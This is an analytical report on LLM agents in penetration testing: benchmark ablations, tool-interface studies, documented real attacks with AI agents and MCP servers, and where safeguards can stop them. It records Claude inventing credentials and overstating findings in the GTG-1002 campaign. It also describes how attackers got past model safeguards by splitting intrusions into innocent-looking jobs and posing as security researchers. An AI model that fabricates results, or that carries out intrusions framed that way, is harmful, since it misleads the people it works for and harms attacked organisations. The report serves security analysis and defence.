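*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) provides better evidence about ability. Deng, Liu and colleagues started with an agent that had only a shell and a simple loop, and added one component at a time until they had PentestGPT v2. They used GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before acting.

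They used three benchmarks. XBOW has 104 web security challenges, most of which take one to three steps. The PentestGPT benchmark has 13 practice machines that the agent must take over completely. GOAD is a practice company network of five Windows machines, where a successful attack takes a chain of five to ten steps. Each row in the table includes the components from the rows above it.

| Configuration | XBOW challenges solved | Practice machines taken over | GOAD machines taken over |
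|---|---|---|---|
| Shell only | 54% | 8 of 13 | 2 of 5 |
| Tool layer added | 68% | 9 of 13 | 2 of 5 |
| Planner added | 77% | 11 of 13 | 3 of 5 |
| Memory added | 85% | 12 of 13 | 4 of 5 |

The tool layer added 14 points on XBOW, or about 15 challenges. Scores varied by only two or three points between trials, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain of one practice machine is less convincing because those results varied by one machine.

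On GOAD, the tool layer did not improve the model's results. The later gains came from the planner, which estimates how hard each line of attack is and abandons those that look hopeless, and from the memory, which stores passwords and open sessions outside the model's context. Both ran on top of the tool layer, so the experiment does not show how well they would work with a plain shell.

The XBOW result is reasonable evidence that a better set of tools helps a model that already has a shell, at least on short tasks. It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from the layer's typed interfaces for 38 programs, because the layer also has skills (the packaged sequences of steps described earlier) and a searchable library of manuals, known vulnerabilities and standard attack procedures. The shell-only agent had none of these.

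The library alone could account for much of the difference. The original PentestGPT works through a shell, and its XBOW score rose from 27% to 38% when Deng and colleagues gave it documentation and usage instructions that it had lacked. It scored the 27% with GPT-4o, a much weaker model than GPT-5.2, so the two gains are not directly comparable.

Knowledge mattered on one of the harder practice machines. PentestGPT v2 got past the login after its library returned an explanation of how PHP compares certain values. The original PentestGPT made 47 failed attempts to crack the password and never tried another approach. Checking its command arguments would not have helped, because the plan was wrong even though the commands were valid.

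A typed interface probably helps. For example, a schema check caught GPT-5's incomplete Metasploit call. But nobody appears to have tested a hacking agent with the same programs and documentation both through a shell and through typed tools, so the claim that typed tools beat a shell is plausible but unproven.

The shell-only agent also did better than its simplicity might suggest. Four older penetration-testing systems scored between 50% and 61% on XBOW when Deng and colleagues ran them with the same model, GPT-5.2. Most of the extra components in these systems seem to have helped the model little.

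### Small steps and whole stages

A typed tool may run one command or carry out a whole stage of an attack. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) compares the two. The paper first appeared in January 2025, but the results here come from a later revision that uses Claude Sonnet 4.

The Incalmo system offers the model five actions: scan a network, search a machine for useful information, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, and copy data out. The model can combine these in short Python programs, for example to scan every network found so far. Prewritten code then carries out each action. For a move to a particular server, the code finds the open routes, looks for a matching exploit in its own library or in Metasploit, and runs it. Incalmo also keeps a database of its discoveries that the model can query, and manages the connections to machines it has taken over.

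Singer and colleagues built 40 simulated company networks of 22 to 50 machines, each with several valuable files or machines. They counted a network as a success if the agent obtained at least one of these in any of five trials. Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 networks with Incalmo and on three with a shell, even though the researchers had written the prompt for the shell version with an expert from a large AI company.

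Incalmo was also fairly consistent, succeeding in all five trials on 28 networks. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees. Incalmo was less thorough, obtaining every valuable target on only nine networks. In some runs, the model stopped after obtaining the first target, although it could have queried Incalmo for other routes.

Agents with a shell often took actions that were irrelevant to any workable attack, such as guessing passwords or attacking services that had no exploitable flaw. In the logs, these made up 47% to 90% of their actions, depending on the model and the network. The agents also got 6% to 41% of the relevant steps wrong. In one run, Sonnet 4 issued 108 commands and accumulated 54,000 tokens of context, including one output of more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

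To find out which part of Incalmo mattered, the researchers tested variants with ten models on ten of the networks. In one variant, they replaced the five actions with 19 smaller ones, such as reading a file or exploiting one particular flaw, but still let the model query the database. None of the models succeeded on any network, whereas each had succeeded on six to nine with the five larger actions. When the researchers kept the larger actions but hid the database and the route finder, the models succeeded on one to five fewer networks.

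This is some evidence against the idea that the benefit comes from typing. Large models with a shell had succeeded on two of these ten networks, so the 19 predefined actions did no better than a shell and possibly worse. The comparison is not quite fair, because the models with the predefined actions could not run any other commands. But it suggests that a server with one tool per program, like several of the Kali servers, will not by itself get a model through a large network. CAI, an open-source agent with a library of low-level MCP tools, also failed on all ten. In one run, it found the web servers, tried three unrelated exploits and stopped.

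But the larger actions also contain expertise that the model would otherwise have to supply, much like PentestChain's fixed list of exploits. In a further test on three networks, Singer and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out all five actions itself through low-level commands, with up to ten steps per action. It failed on all three networks, but succeeded on all three when it handled only the movement between machines and ordinary code did the rest.

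The benchmark also suits Incalmo, because the same team built the networks and the actions, every network contains known vulnerabilities, and no defender tries to detect or block the attack. Incalmo's library might not help on a network with an unfamiliar flaw. Even so, the difference between 37 successes and three is too large to dismiss. It shows that a program can supply much of the skill a model lacks, if someone has already built that skill into the program.

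Deng and colleagues found something similar when they tested PentestGPT v2 on GOAD, a network of five Windows machines. Better access to individual programs did not help, but a planner and a memory outside the model doubled the number of machines it took over. Neither system depends on MCP for these gains, since Incalmo's actions are Python functions and PentestGPT v2's tool layer is part of the agent's own code.

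### One tool or ten

Server developers also must decide how to divide a set of functions into tools. *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly, although with no hacking tasks. Its simulated MCP servers, for places such as homes, farms and warehouses, offered the same functions as eight to ten tools, four, two or one. Nine models small enough to run locally, from 268 million to 20.9 billion parameters, attempted 81 tasks three times with each version.

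| Tools offered | Tasks completed | Arguments correct | Runs without any tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 42% | 20% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 49% | 40% | 10.7% |
| 2 | 42% | 38% | 14.6% |
| 1 | 36% | 26% | 28.2% |

The four-tool version worked best for eight of the nine models. Paschalides and colleagues report an average advantage of 16.4% (about 7 percentage points) over the version with eight to ten tools and 33.6% (about 13 points) over the single tool. With a single tool, the model has to choose the operation through an argument, and in more than a quarter of runs it answered without calling the tool.

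The four-tool version also reduces the number of steps in some tasks. To secure a smart home for the night, the model needs eight calls with the single-purpose tools, three with the four broader tools, and five with either the two-tool or the one-tool version. One of the four tools sets a whole room to night mode, so part of the benefit may come from larger actions, as in *Incalmo*, rather than from having fewer tools.

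The paper also reports that a model with 3.2 billion parameters and the best interface beats one with 20.9 billion and a poor interface, and concludes that design can matter more than size. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the smaller model also wins when both have the four tools, by 61% to 44%. The larger model had errors in more than half of all its runs, mostly because it wrote malformed calls.

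The results are a reason to group related functions by task in security servers. The longest list tested had ten tools, so the results do not show what happens with 150. They also are not evidence against a passthrough tool for shell commands, because the single tool in this experiment had an unfamiliar set of operations, whereas models are trained on many manuals and tutorials that contain shell commands.

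### The same task through MCP and the command line

All four versions in *MCP-GRANITE* used MCP, so the experiment cannot show what the protocol contributes. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering this question. In August 2026, the researchers had agents complete a routine software task on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Each agent had to find a reported problem, create a branch (a separate copy of the code), apply a supplied correction, commit it, ask for it to be merged, and count some files. The researchers then checked the repository themselves instead of relying on the agent's account.

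The study used five models and seven scaffolds. Five of the scaffolds support MCP and ran the task in two ways, once with GitHub's official MCP server, which has 44 tools, and once with a shell and GitHub's command-line program. The other two, pi and Tau, don't support MCP and used only the command line. The table covers the five that ran the task both ways. Most configurations ran once in the main experiment, and those with the two locally hosted models were then repeated three times each.

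| | Command line | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs, main experiment | 3 of 19 | 3 of 19 |
| Failed runs, repetitions | 4 of 29 | 4 of 29 |
| Failed runs without the smallest model, main experiment | 1 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Failed runs without the smallest model, repetitions | 0 of 14 | 3 of 15 |
| Share of spending that went on failed runs, main experiment | 2.2% | 12.9% |

Failures were equally common with both interfaces but cost more through MCP. The three failed MCP runs cost $0.41 at list prices and the three failed command-line runs cost $0.06, sums so small that a single expensive run can completely change the percentages. The MCP share was more than 40% before the researchers corrected a mistake in one scaffold's login settings.

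MCP looks less reliable when the smallest model, with 27 billion parameters, is excluded. But all three remaining MCP failures in the repetitions come from one combination, the scaffold qwen-code with the model GLM-5.2. That combination also failed in the main experiment and never completed the task through MCP. Alier Forment and colleagues split the data this way after seeing where the failures were, so the split is better treated as a lead for another study than as a result.

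Neither MCP nor the command line consistently used fewer input tokens in successful runs. In 13 cases, the same scaffold and model completed the task with both interfaces. The MCP run used between 0.43 and 29 times as many input tokens as the command-line run, with a median of 0.93. Repeating an identical configuration typically changed the token count by a factor of 1.5, and most of the differences between interfaces were no larger than that.

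The scaffold made a clearer difference. With no MCP server, a median successful run took 14,660 input tokens in pi and 410,797 in Claude Code, 28 times as many. Tau, an independent program with a similar minimal design, used nearly as few as pi. The 27-billion-parameter model finished the task with 17,416 tokens in Tau, but took 2.4 million tokens and 108 tool calls in Codex with the MCP server. These scaffolds differ in many ways, so the figures do not show which features are responsible, and missing MCP support may have little to do with the difference.

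Even the effect of how a scaffold loads tool definitions is hard to isolate. Hermes, the only scaffold that fetched definitions on demand, used a median of 70,836 tokens with MCP, while the four that sent the full catalogue every time used 216,986. But Hermes also used only 83,954 tokens on the command line, so it may use fewer tokens whatever the interface.

The researchers also found that agents do not always use an attached server. In an earlier experiment, all 21 runs were connected to GitHub's server, but only six used the MCP tools exclusively. Another six did everything through the shell. Others mixed the two, sent web requests directly to GitHub, or called no tools. (The paper's counts add up to 25, so some runs probably fall into more than one group.) Instructing agents to use a particular interface made little difference.

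In the main experiment, the researchers withheld GitHub credentials from the shell when they wanted the agent to use MCP. Even then, only 11 of the 17 MCP runs with recorded tool calls used only the server's tools. A study that compares a Kali server with a bare shell therefore has to check which tools the model called. Otherwise, it may credit the server with work the agent did in the shell, or the reverse.

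GitHub and Kali both have mature command-line programs that models already know how to use. pi and Tau completed all eight of their runs in the main experiment and 11 of 12 in the repetitions, which shows that this kind of work does not require MCP. This may not hold for graphical programs such as Burp or IDA.

With the same tools and scaffold, using MCP would probably make almost no difference to how well a model attacks targets. The model would see the same tool definitions if a programmer had built the tools into the scaffold. MCP may still help indirectly by making tools easier to connect, but none of these experiments measures that.

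### Whether stronger models gain less

If tools mainly supply knowledge that a model lacks, better models should need them less. Deng and colleagues argue that this has already happened to many older designs. Across five penetration-testing systems, XBOW scores ranged from 27% to 39% with GPT-4o and from 40% to 49% with GPT-5. The best system's lead over the worst fell from 44% to 22.5% in relative terms, but only from 12 to nine percentage points. The gap did not continue to close with GPT-5.2 in thinking mode, with which four of the same systems scored between 50% and 61%.

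PentestGPT v2 kept a large lead over the best older system with all three newer models. In thinking mode, the lead was 24 points with GPT-5.2, 25 with Gemini 3 Pro and 31 with Claude Opus 4.5. These figures measure the whole system, including the planner and the memory, so they do not show that typed tools or documentation help a strong model as much as a weak one.

Incalmo narrowed the gap between weak and strong models. On a network modelled on the Equifax breach, the small Claude 3.5 Haiku obtained the contents of all the databases through Incalmo, while the larger Sonnet 4 with a shell obtained a single file. A model that could plan and carry out the whole attack from a shell would gain much less from Incalmo. None of the models in that study could do so, but all of them date from mid-2025 or earlier.

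The interface may also help or hurt weaker models more than stronger ones. In Doria and colleagues' test without IDA's server, only the open-weight models clearly improved. In two scaffolds of the GitHub experiment, the 27-billion-parameter model failed on the command line but succeeded through MCP. *MCP-GRANITE* found only a slight difference by size. Reducing the number of tools from between eight and ten to four raised completion by 7.0 points for models under eight billion parameters and by 6.6 points for the rest, though even the largest of these models is small by current standards.

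The choice of benchmark will affect the results of later tests. PentestGPT v2 already solves 91% of XBOW with Opus 4.5, so a stronger model may appear to gain little from tools there only because few challenges are left. Larger networks such as GOAD leave more room for improvement, but the tool layer added nothing on GOAD, even for GPT-5.2.

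## Use of these servers in real attacks

The experiments described so far ran on practice machines and test accounts. Information about real attacks comes mostly from companies that sell AI models or security products. A model provider can read the prompts and tool calls that reach its own models. A security company works from the traces attackers leave on a victim's network or on their own poorly secured servers. Neither usually sees the whole attack, and both have a commercial interest in how the public understands it.

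### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered a group using the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it found and notified the authorities and affected organisations.

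The group had built its own framework around Claude Code and several MCP servers. A human operator entered a target, and the framework divided the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, for separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to work for security companies doing defensive tests. The framework tracked each attack's progress and combined results from different sessions.

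Anthropic lists five kinds of MCP server in the framework:

- remote command execution on dedicated penetration-testing machines
- browser automation, for exploring web applications
- code analysis
- integration with testing frameworks, for checking suspected weaknesses
- callback communication, for confirming that an exploit had worked because the target contacted an outside address

Several of these have public counterparts. The first does the same job as a Kali server, the second does the same job as Playwright MCP, and the last resembles Burp's Collaborator. Anthropic does not name the programs behind them, but says they were overwhelmingly open-source tools, including network scanners, password crackers and binary analysis suites. The group did its own programming mainly to connect these tools.

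In one example, Claude scanned a target and found a flaw that let outsiders make the target's server send requests for them. It wrote and tested an exploit, then reported the result. After a person approved the attack, Claude used the exploit to get in and explored the internal network. Claude worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes.

In another example, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, extracted password hashes, created an account for later access, and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. That took two to six hours, plus five to twenty minutes for a person to review the findings and approve what to take.

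### The 80–90% estimate

Anthropic estimates from the pace, number and pattern of requests that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. At its peak, the framework made thousands of requests, several per second. No person could type that fast, so software was clearly running the attack from step to step. The pace is weaker evidence of who made the important decisions.

Anthropic puts the human share at 10–20% of total effort, but does not publish the calculation or define a unit of work. If the shortest human and AI times in each example go together, as do the longest, people contributed only 3% to 5% of the time. Anthropic's figure is perhaps higher because it includes choosing targets and starting the campaigns.

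A model could do 90% of the tactical work while a person still controlled every major escalation. People decided when to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials to reach other machines, and which data to keep.

Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. Some of the credentials it claimed to have obtained did not work, and some of its "critical discoveries" were public information. The operators therefore had to spend time checking its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic does not say how often the claims were false or how long the checking took. Doria and colleagues saw similar fabrications in reverse engineering.

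Outsiders cannot verify much of this account because Anthropic names no victims and publishes no technical indicators, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other companies could use to look for the same activity. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, has a detailed entry on the campaign, but it appears to restate Anthropic's report without independent confirmation. The entry describes the group a little more cautiously, as having a "likely China nexus".

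Anthropic is in a good position to know what its own model did, and the invented credentials it reported reflect poorly on Claude. I trust its description of the tool calls more than the attribution to a state or the exact percentage, because those require more interpretation.

A year later, Google's analysts said in their report on the third quarter of 2026 that they had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous pipeline against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*. This is consistent with Anthropic's account, because people approved the main steps of GTG-1002's attacks, but it counts against describing the campaign as an attack without human involvement.

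### HexStrike AI, from rumour to intrusions

In September 2025, within weeks of GTG-1002's campaign, a post on the blog The Control Stack (2025) claimed that criminals had used HexStrike AI, the server with more than 150 tools, to exploit newly discovered flaws within hours. The post wrongly expands MCP as "Multi-agent Management Protocol", which casts doubt on its technical details. It is evidence that people were talking about criminal use, but not that any particular attack took place.

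Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) gives the first good evidence that a state-backed group was interested in these servers. APT31, a group based in China, told Google's Gemini model that it was a security researcher trying out HexStrike's MCP tools. The group then had Gemini analyse possible attacks on specific US targets, including the results of database-attack tests.

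Google says the researcher story was made up, so the prompt does not prove that APT31 had connected HexStrike AI to anything. The test results suggest that someone had at least probed a target, though perhaps with other software. Google disabled the group's accounts and other assets and did not report a break-in, so the case is best treated as an experiment.

The same report describes Xanthorox, a service sold to criminals as a custom, privately hosted AI for writing malware and phishing messages. Google found that it actually ran on commercial models, including Gemini, and used MCP servers to connect them to HexStrike AI and three other open-source products. A customer could therefore use HexStrike AI without knowing its name or setting it up. Google shut down the accounts it found but did not describe any attack by a Xanthorox customer. It also said financially motivated attackers had not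 yet made breakthroughs in AI tools.

By May, a suspected Chinese group had used HexStrike AI against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform, according to the next edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The group added Graphiti, a memory system that recorded what the agent had learned about the targets. The agent used these records to choose between tools such as subfinder, which looks for a company's web addresses, and httpx, which checks which of them respond. A separate framework, Strix, looked for vulnerabilities and tested whether they were real.

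A similar memory helped Deng and colleagues' agent on GOAD. However, Google describes only reconnaissance and vulnerability testing by the group, and does not report that the group got into either organisation.

In November, Google named HexStrike AI as one of several frameworks attackers were using in intrusions, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*. This is the strongest report of its use so far, but the article does not describe a HexStrike AI intrusion in detail.

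### CyberStrikeAI and the FortiGate campaign

A developer who uses the name Ed1s0nZ published CyberStrikeAI, one of the agents that Peng and colleagues tested, in late 2025. A project description quoted in the Russian security magazine Хакер (2026) advertises built-in support for MCP and AI agents. The agent works with GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models, and its tools include Nmap, Metasploit, password crackers and programs for extracting passwords from Windows.

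CyberStrikeAI also includes a command-and-control server, which lets an attacker manage machines after breaking in without needing a separate program. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, contrasts this with HexStrike AI, which it associates with finding and exploiting weaknesses.

CyberStrikeAI's first known use in an attack was against Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls. In February 2026, Amazon reported that an attacker had used Claude and DeepSeek to help compromise more than 600 of them in 55 countries. Team Cymru, a company that analyses internet traffic, then linked the campaign to CyberStrikeAI, according to The Hacker News' *Open-Source CyberStrikeAI Deployed in AI-Driven FortiGate Attacks Across 55 Countries* (2026). The suspected attacker spoke Russian, although the tool came from a developer in China.

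A server that the attacker had used to scan for vulnerable firewalls identified itself as running CyberStrikeAI, and traffic records showed that the server had communicated with targeted FortiGate devices. The attacker therefore very likely had CyberStrikeAI installed, but this evidence does not show which steps the tool carried out or how many of the 600 compromises depended on it.

### An attack on an educational institution

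In November 2026, Kaspersky published a much fuller account of CyberStrikeAI in use. *Kaspersky, eğitim kurumlarına yönelik yapay zeka ajanlı saldırıları ortaya çıkardı* reports attacks in September and October on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. In the incident Kaspersky reconstructed, the attackers took over a Windows domain, which is a group of centrally managed computers. Anyone who controls a domain administrator's account can control nearly everything in the domain.

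Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) gives the timeline:

| Stage | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Entry through a database server, then reconnaissance | By hand | About a day |
| Pause | None | Two weeks |
| Securing continued access and examining the first machine | CyberStrikeAI | Two minutes |
| Mapping the domain | CyberStrikeAI | About five hours |
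| Moving between machines, collecting credentials and exporting a database | CyberStrikeAI | Less than an hour, a few days later |

The attackers compromised the domain administrators' accounts three to four days after installing CyberStrikeAI's implant, a small program that carries out commands on the victim's machine. The three CyberStrikeAI stages in the table add up to only about six hours. The operator may have spent much of the remaining time away or reviewing results, so the total time is a poor measure of how fast the model worked. The attackers had also already broken in before the agent started.

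The model ran on the attackers' server, and the implant contained no AI. Kaspersky describes a single server program that ran security utilities through MCP, assigned tasks to the implant, and managed webshells, which are scripts that let an attacker control a website's server. By this account, MCP connected the model to the utilities, and the implant was an ordinary remote-control program.

CNews' *«Лаборатория Касперского» представила первый подробный технический анализ реальной атаки на организации* (2026) describes the intended division of work, in which a person sets the tasks and the model can choose tools, write commands and interpret the results. It is harder to establish how far the attackers followed this division in any one incident, because a command looks much the same on the victim's machine whether a person or a model chose it. The first stage took two minutes, which strongly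 suggests automation, but that could have been an ordinary script rather than a model.

Kaspersky found comments in Chinese, use of a Chinese internet service, and server restarts mostly during business hours in UTC+8. These clues suggest a Chinese-speaking operator, but Kaspersky did not attribute the attacks to a known group and could not confirm that one operator controlled all the servers it found.

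The attack techniques were familiar. Kaspersky's products detected the credential theft, the queries that mapped the domain, and the traffic to the attackers' server. Kaspersky sells these products, so it has a reason to emphasise that existing defences work. Still, its explanation is plausible, because an agent running well-known programs leaves many of the same traces as a person running them.

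### ThreatBook withdraws the open-source version

The security company ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI in September and discontinued its open-source version on 26 November 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Creator Shuts Down Open-Source AI Offensive Framework*, ThreatBook said that attackers were increasingly using such frameworks to work at a new speed and scale. The company removed the project from GitHub but still offers a closed edition to verified businesses, and says it can revoke their access if they misuse it.

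By then, the project had more than 1,300 forks (copies that other developers can change and publish) and 7,400 stars. At least some independent forks were still online after the withdrawal, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI After Hackers Use It* (2026). ThreatBook warned users that such copies might not be safe.

### Google's November report and official warnings

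Google's November report covers attacks by criminals and suspected Chinese espionage groups. It found that open-source frameworks could find and exploit simple vulnerabilities and change tactics in response to the target. They also "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to detect. Noisy agents are probably overrepresented in the public record, since defenders are more likely to document them.

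Not every framework in the report has a known connection to MCP. Help Net Security also lists ARTEX, CAIRN and PentAGI, but does not say whether they use the protocol. The documented connections are as follows:

| System | How it uses MCP | Strongest use reported |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002's own framework | Several specialised MCP servers | A handful of confirmed intrusions |
| HexStrike AI | Offers its security tools through MCP | Use in intrusions, without a detailed case |
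| Xanthorox | Reaches HexStrike AI and other products through MCP servers | Sale to criminals |
| CyberStrikeAI | Runs security utilities through MCP | Takeover of a Windows domain |

Google also reported the first case it had seen of attackers fully automating both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws. On an exposed server, its analysts found a framework called exploit_agent, which compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, infers which flaw the update fixed, then writes and runs an exploit. The server also held data stolen from victims, although a comment in its settings described exploit_agent as a pilot. The finding goes further than Google's third-quarter report, but Help Net Security does not mention MCP in connection with it.

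Other AI-written exploits did not work. Hundreds of these appeared online after two flaws in the programming language PHP received official fixes in October. People had to check them, as they did GTG-1002's false findings.

In October, India's computer emergency response team warned financial and cryptocurrency organisations about a group that used several AI tools, including CyberStrikeAI. On 13 November, the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, which attackers had used since at least August against organisations in government, finance, healthcare, energy and other sectors.

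Later that month, agencies in Italy and Switzerland warned about automated attacks using several frameworks, including CyberStrikeAI. The Italian agency said the agents had combined minor weaknesses into complex attacks and written malicious code as they went. It added that this let even loosely organised attackers achieve results that had previously required skilled operators.

The number of people using these frameworks is uncertain. Team Cymru found CyberStrikeAI at 21 internet addresses between 20 January and 26 February 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reported that in November the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that scans the internet, counted more than 4,200 servers running such frameworks. About 6% of them, or roughly 250, were linked to CyberStrikeAI. The two organisations may have searched differently, so the figures are only a rough indication of growth. Some of the servers may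 belong to legitimate testers.

### What the tools, the model and the operator contributed

Most of the security programs used in these attacks, such as scanners, password crackers and Metasploit, were available long before MCP, and attackers could already write scripts to run them in sequence. A model could now read each result, choose the next program and do this for many targets at once. GTG-1002's tools determined much of what Claude could do, but they do not explain why the group needed so few people to operate them.

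Attacks reported by the security company CrowdStrike suggest that attackers can do without specialised MCP servers. Between May and August 2026, CrowdStrike found four groups or individuals who had left their attack frameworks in publicly accessible folders. The available accounts describe Claude Code, prewritten workflows and skills, but no MCP servers. The attackers may not have needed MCP because a shell was available, or the accounts may leave out servers that they did use.

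The least skilled of the four attackers, a man in Indonesia, used 819 skills from public repositories, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは。クラウドストライクが解明* (2026). He compromised several Indonesian government domains and some private organisations despite knowing little about security. He sometimes had to push the model to keep trying to get past a defence, kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер* reports.

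This case supports the idea that packaged expertise, as in Incalmo, matters more than how a model connects to its tools. CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that agents may be turning basic intrusions into a commodity. However, CrowdStrike's sample includes only attackers who carelessly exposed their own files, so it may underrepresent skilled ones.

In one of Google's cases, the attacker also needed little custom software. Help Net Security reports that a suspected criminal used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of credentials in less than six hours. The attacker ran the campaign from an organisation's cloud systems, and the six hours do not include the time taken to break into them.

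The same report describes a Chinese espionage group that used Burp Suite to look for flaws in web applications while Claude, Gemini or Codex wrote exploit scripts. The report does not say whether a model operated Burp through an MCP server or a person used it through its normal interface.

The model's contribution is clearest where it had to adapt. In GTG-1002's campaign, Claude wrote an exploit for the flaw it had found and worked out which stolen credentials opened which systems. A server that runs commands cannot do either task. Claude also produced the false findings, which the attackers needed enough knowledge to recognise.

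Operators contributed more than the short approval times suggest. GTG-1002's operators chose the targets and built the framework. In the attack on the educational institution, the operators broke in by hand before installing the agent. Anthropic separately studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and concluded that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. The study covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, but its conclusion fits GTG-1002, whose main technical work was connecting existing tools.

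CrowdStrike's account of an ARTEX attack on a Greek government body shows what an operator can add. The operator supplied a 2022 file containing authentication keys that the organisation had probably never replaced. The agent used those keys to forge an administrator's login token and read mailboxes, which contained settings for the organisation's remote-access system. To reach the internal network, it also needed a key that the operator said came from a May 2024 email leak.

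## Approvals, scope checks and flaws in the servers

In attacks that use MCP, a command passes through a model, a host and a server before it reaches the target, and any of the three could stop it. Whether they do depends on who controls them. Text from the target returns through the same chain and can endanger the person running the test.

### Five places to stop a port scan

If a tester asks a model to scan 192.0.2.15 for open ports, the model may refuse, because its developer trained it to turn down harmful requests. But it can judge the request only from the conversation, and small changes in the set-up can affect its decision. For example, the agent that Luo and colleagues tested began far more attacks with HexStrike AI connected than without it. Further training can also weaken refusals, according to the survey of MCP defences in *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026).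 Anyone with a model's weights can do this deliberately.

If the model writes the tool call, the model's provider may notice misuse. The provider can compare thousands of calls from one account and close the account, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware has no provider to check for misuse. If they run it on rented hardware, the company that owns the hardware could check, but it may not.

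The host can then show the call to the user and wait for approval. Pentest-Tools.com, a commercial scanning service, promises in *Pentest-Tools.com MCP server* that every call needs approval before it runs. According to its FAQ, the client asks for that approval and some clients let users turn this off, so the promise depends on software the company doesn't write. Approval also protects the user from the model's mistakes, but it doesn't protect the target of a malicious user, because that user will approve the scan.

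The server can check the address against a list of permitted targets. PentestChain, the system with the fixed list of exploits, sets this list when the server starts, so neither the model nor the host can add a target during the test. This is safer than putting the limits in a prompt, because ordinary code checks them. But a list of addresses only approximates what the tester and the owner agreed. One address may serve websites for several companies. And once an exploit has opened a session, the model can send commands that reach other machines from the compromised one, without giving the server a new address to check.

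Anyone who can edit the server's code can delete the list, but that does not work if the scanner runs on someone else's computers. For example, Pentest-Tools.com publishes the code of its MCP server but runs the scans on its own service. The scans require a paid plan and a key, which the company can presumably cancel.

Finally, the network can block the scan. A careful tester puts Kali behind a firewall that allows traffic only to the agreed targets, which works even if the model, the host and the server all fail to stop the scan. An intruder will not do this, but his internet provider or the target's owner can still block his traffic.

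| Point of control | Who controls it | Does it bind someone who runs an open-weight model and edits the server? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's refusal | The model's developer | No, he can retrain the model or choose another |
| Misuse detection | The model's provider | No, if he runs the model on his own hardware |
| Request for approval | The host's developer and the user | No, he is the user |
| List of permitted targets | Whoever runs the server | No, unless the server belongs to somebody else |
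| The network | The operator, internet companies and the target's owner | Yes, where other people control it |

The only remaining safeguards against such a person are the network and the target's own defences. Many known attackers, however, have used commercial models. GTG-1002, APT31 and the sellers of Xanthorox all did, and the providers closed their accounts. But the reports of these cases come from the providers, who cannot see attacks that use privately run models.

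### The same scan in a test and an intrusion

A port scan sends the same messages whether or not the owner has agreed to it. The permission is in a contract that the model normally doesn't see. A user can describe the contract or paste it into the conversation, but an intruder can invent one. PentestChain's target list has the same weakness, because it records what the operator typed, which may not match what the owner allowed.

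Judging each call separately also produces many false alarms, because most people who run scans are probably not intruders. Suppose a provider sees a million scan requests and 1,000 of them come from intruders. Its detector flags 90% of the intruders' requests and 1% of everyone else's:

1,000 × 0.90 = 900 requests from intruders

999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990 other requests

Only about one flagged request in twelve comes from an intruder. If the provider blocks them all, it mostly blocks legitimate work.

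A longer record of an account's activity is more informative, because a penetration tester is unlikely to attack 30 unrelated organisations and sort the stolen data by its intelligence value. But the operator can spread the work over several accounts, and GTG-1002's framework divided an attack into jobs that each looked legitimate. Authorised testers also imitate whole intrusions, including the theft of passwords, so even a complete record may be ambiguous.

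Independent proof of permission would help more. A scanning service could, for example, ask a customer to prove control of a website by putting a particular file on it. This would be harder for a model provider, because it does not run the scan and may not know which machine a command will reach.

### Open publication and withdrawal

The first argument for publishing these servers openly is that defenders in small organisations can use them for free to look for weaknesses before an intruder does. Patel and colleagues designed PentestChain for organisations that cannot afford regular testing, and they cite an estimate that the world is short of 4.8 million security workers.

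Open code also lets outsiders test the tools. In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for security flaws in MCP servers and chose open-source ones so they could check their predictions against the code. They found that 3,007 of the 18,770 servers in the official MCP registry (16%) offered only a remote address, with no package or source code to inspect. Companies that make detection products can also study an attack framework's code to learn what traces it leaves.

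The argument for restricting these tools is that they save an intruder the same work they save a defender. Patel and colleagues acknowledge this, but they say PentestChain contains no new exploits, so it adds risk only through "accessibility and scale". But Incalmo also used known attacks, and Claude Sonnet 4 broke into far more networks with it than with a shell. A program that puts an attack together gives a new capability to someone who couldn't do it himself. PentestChain's safety controls are on by default, but anyone with the source code can remove them.

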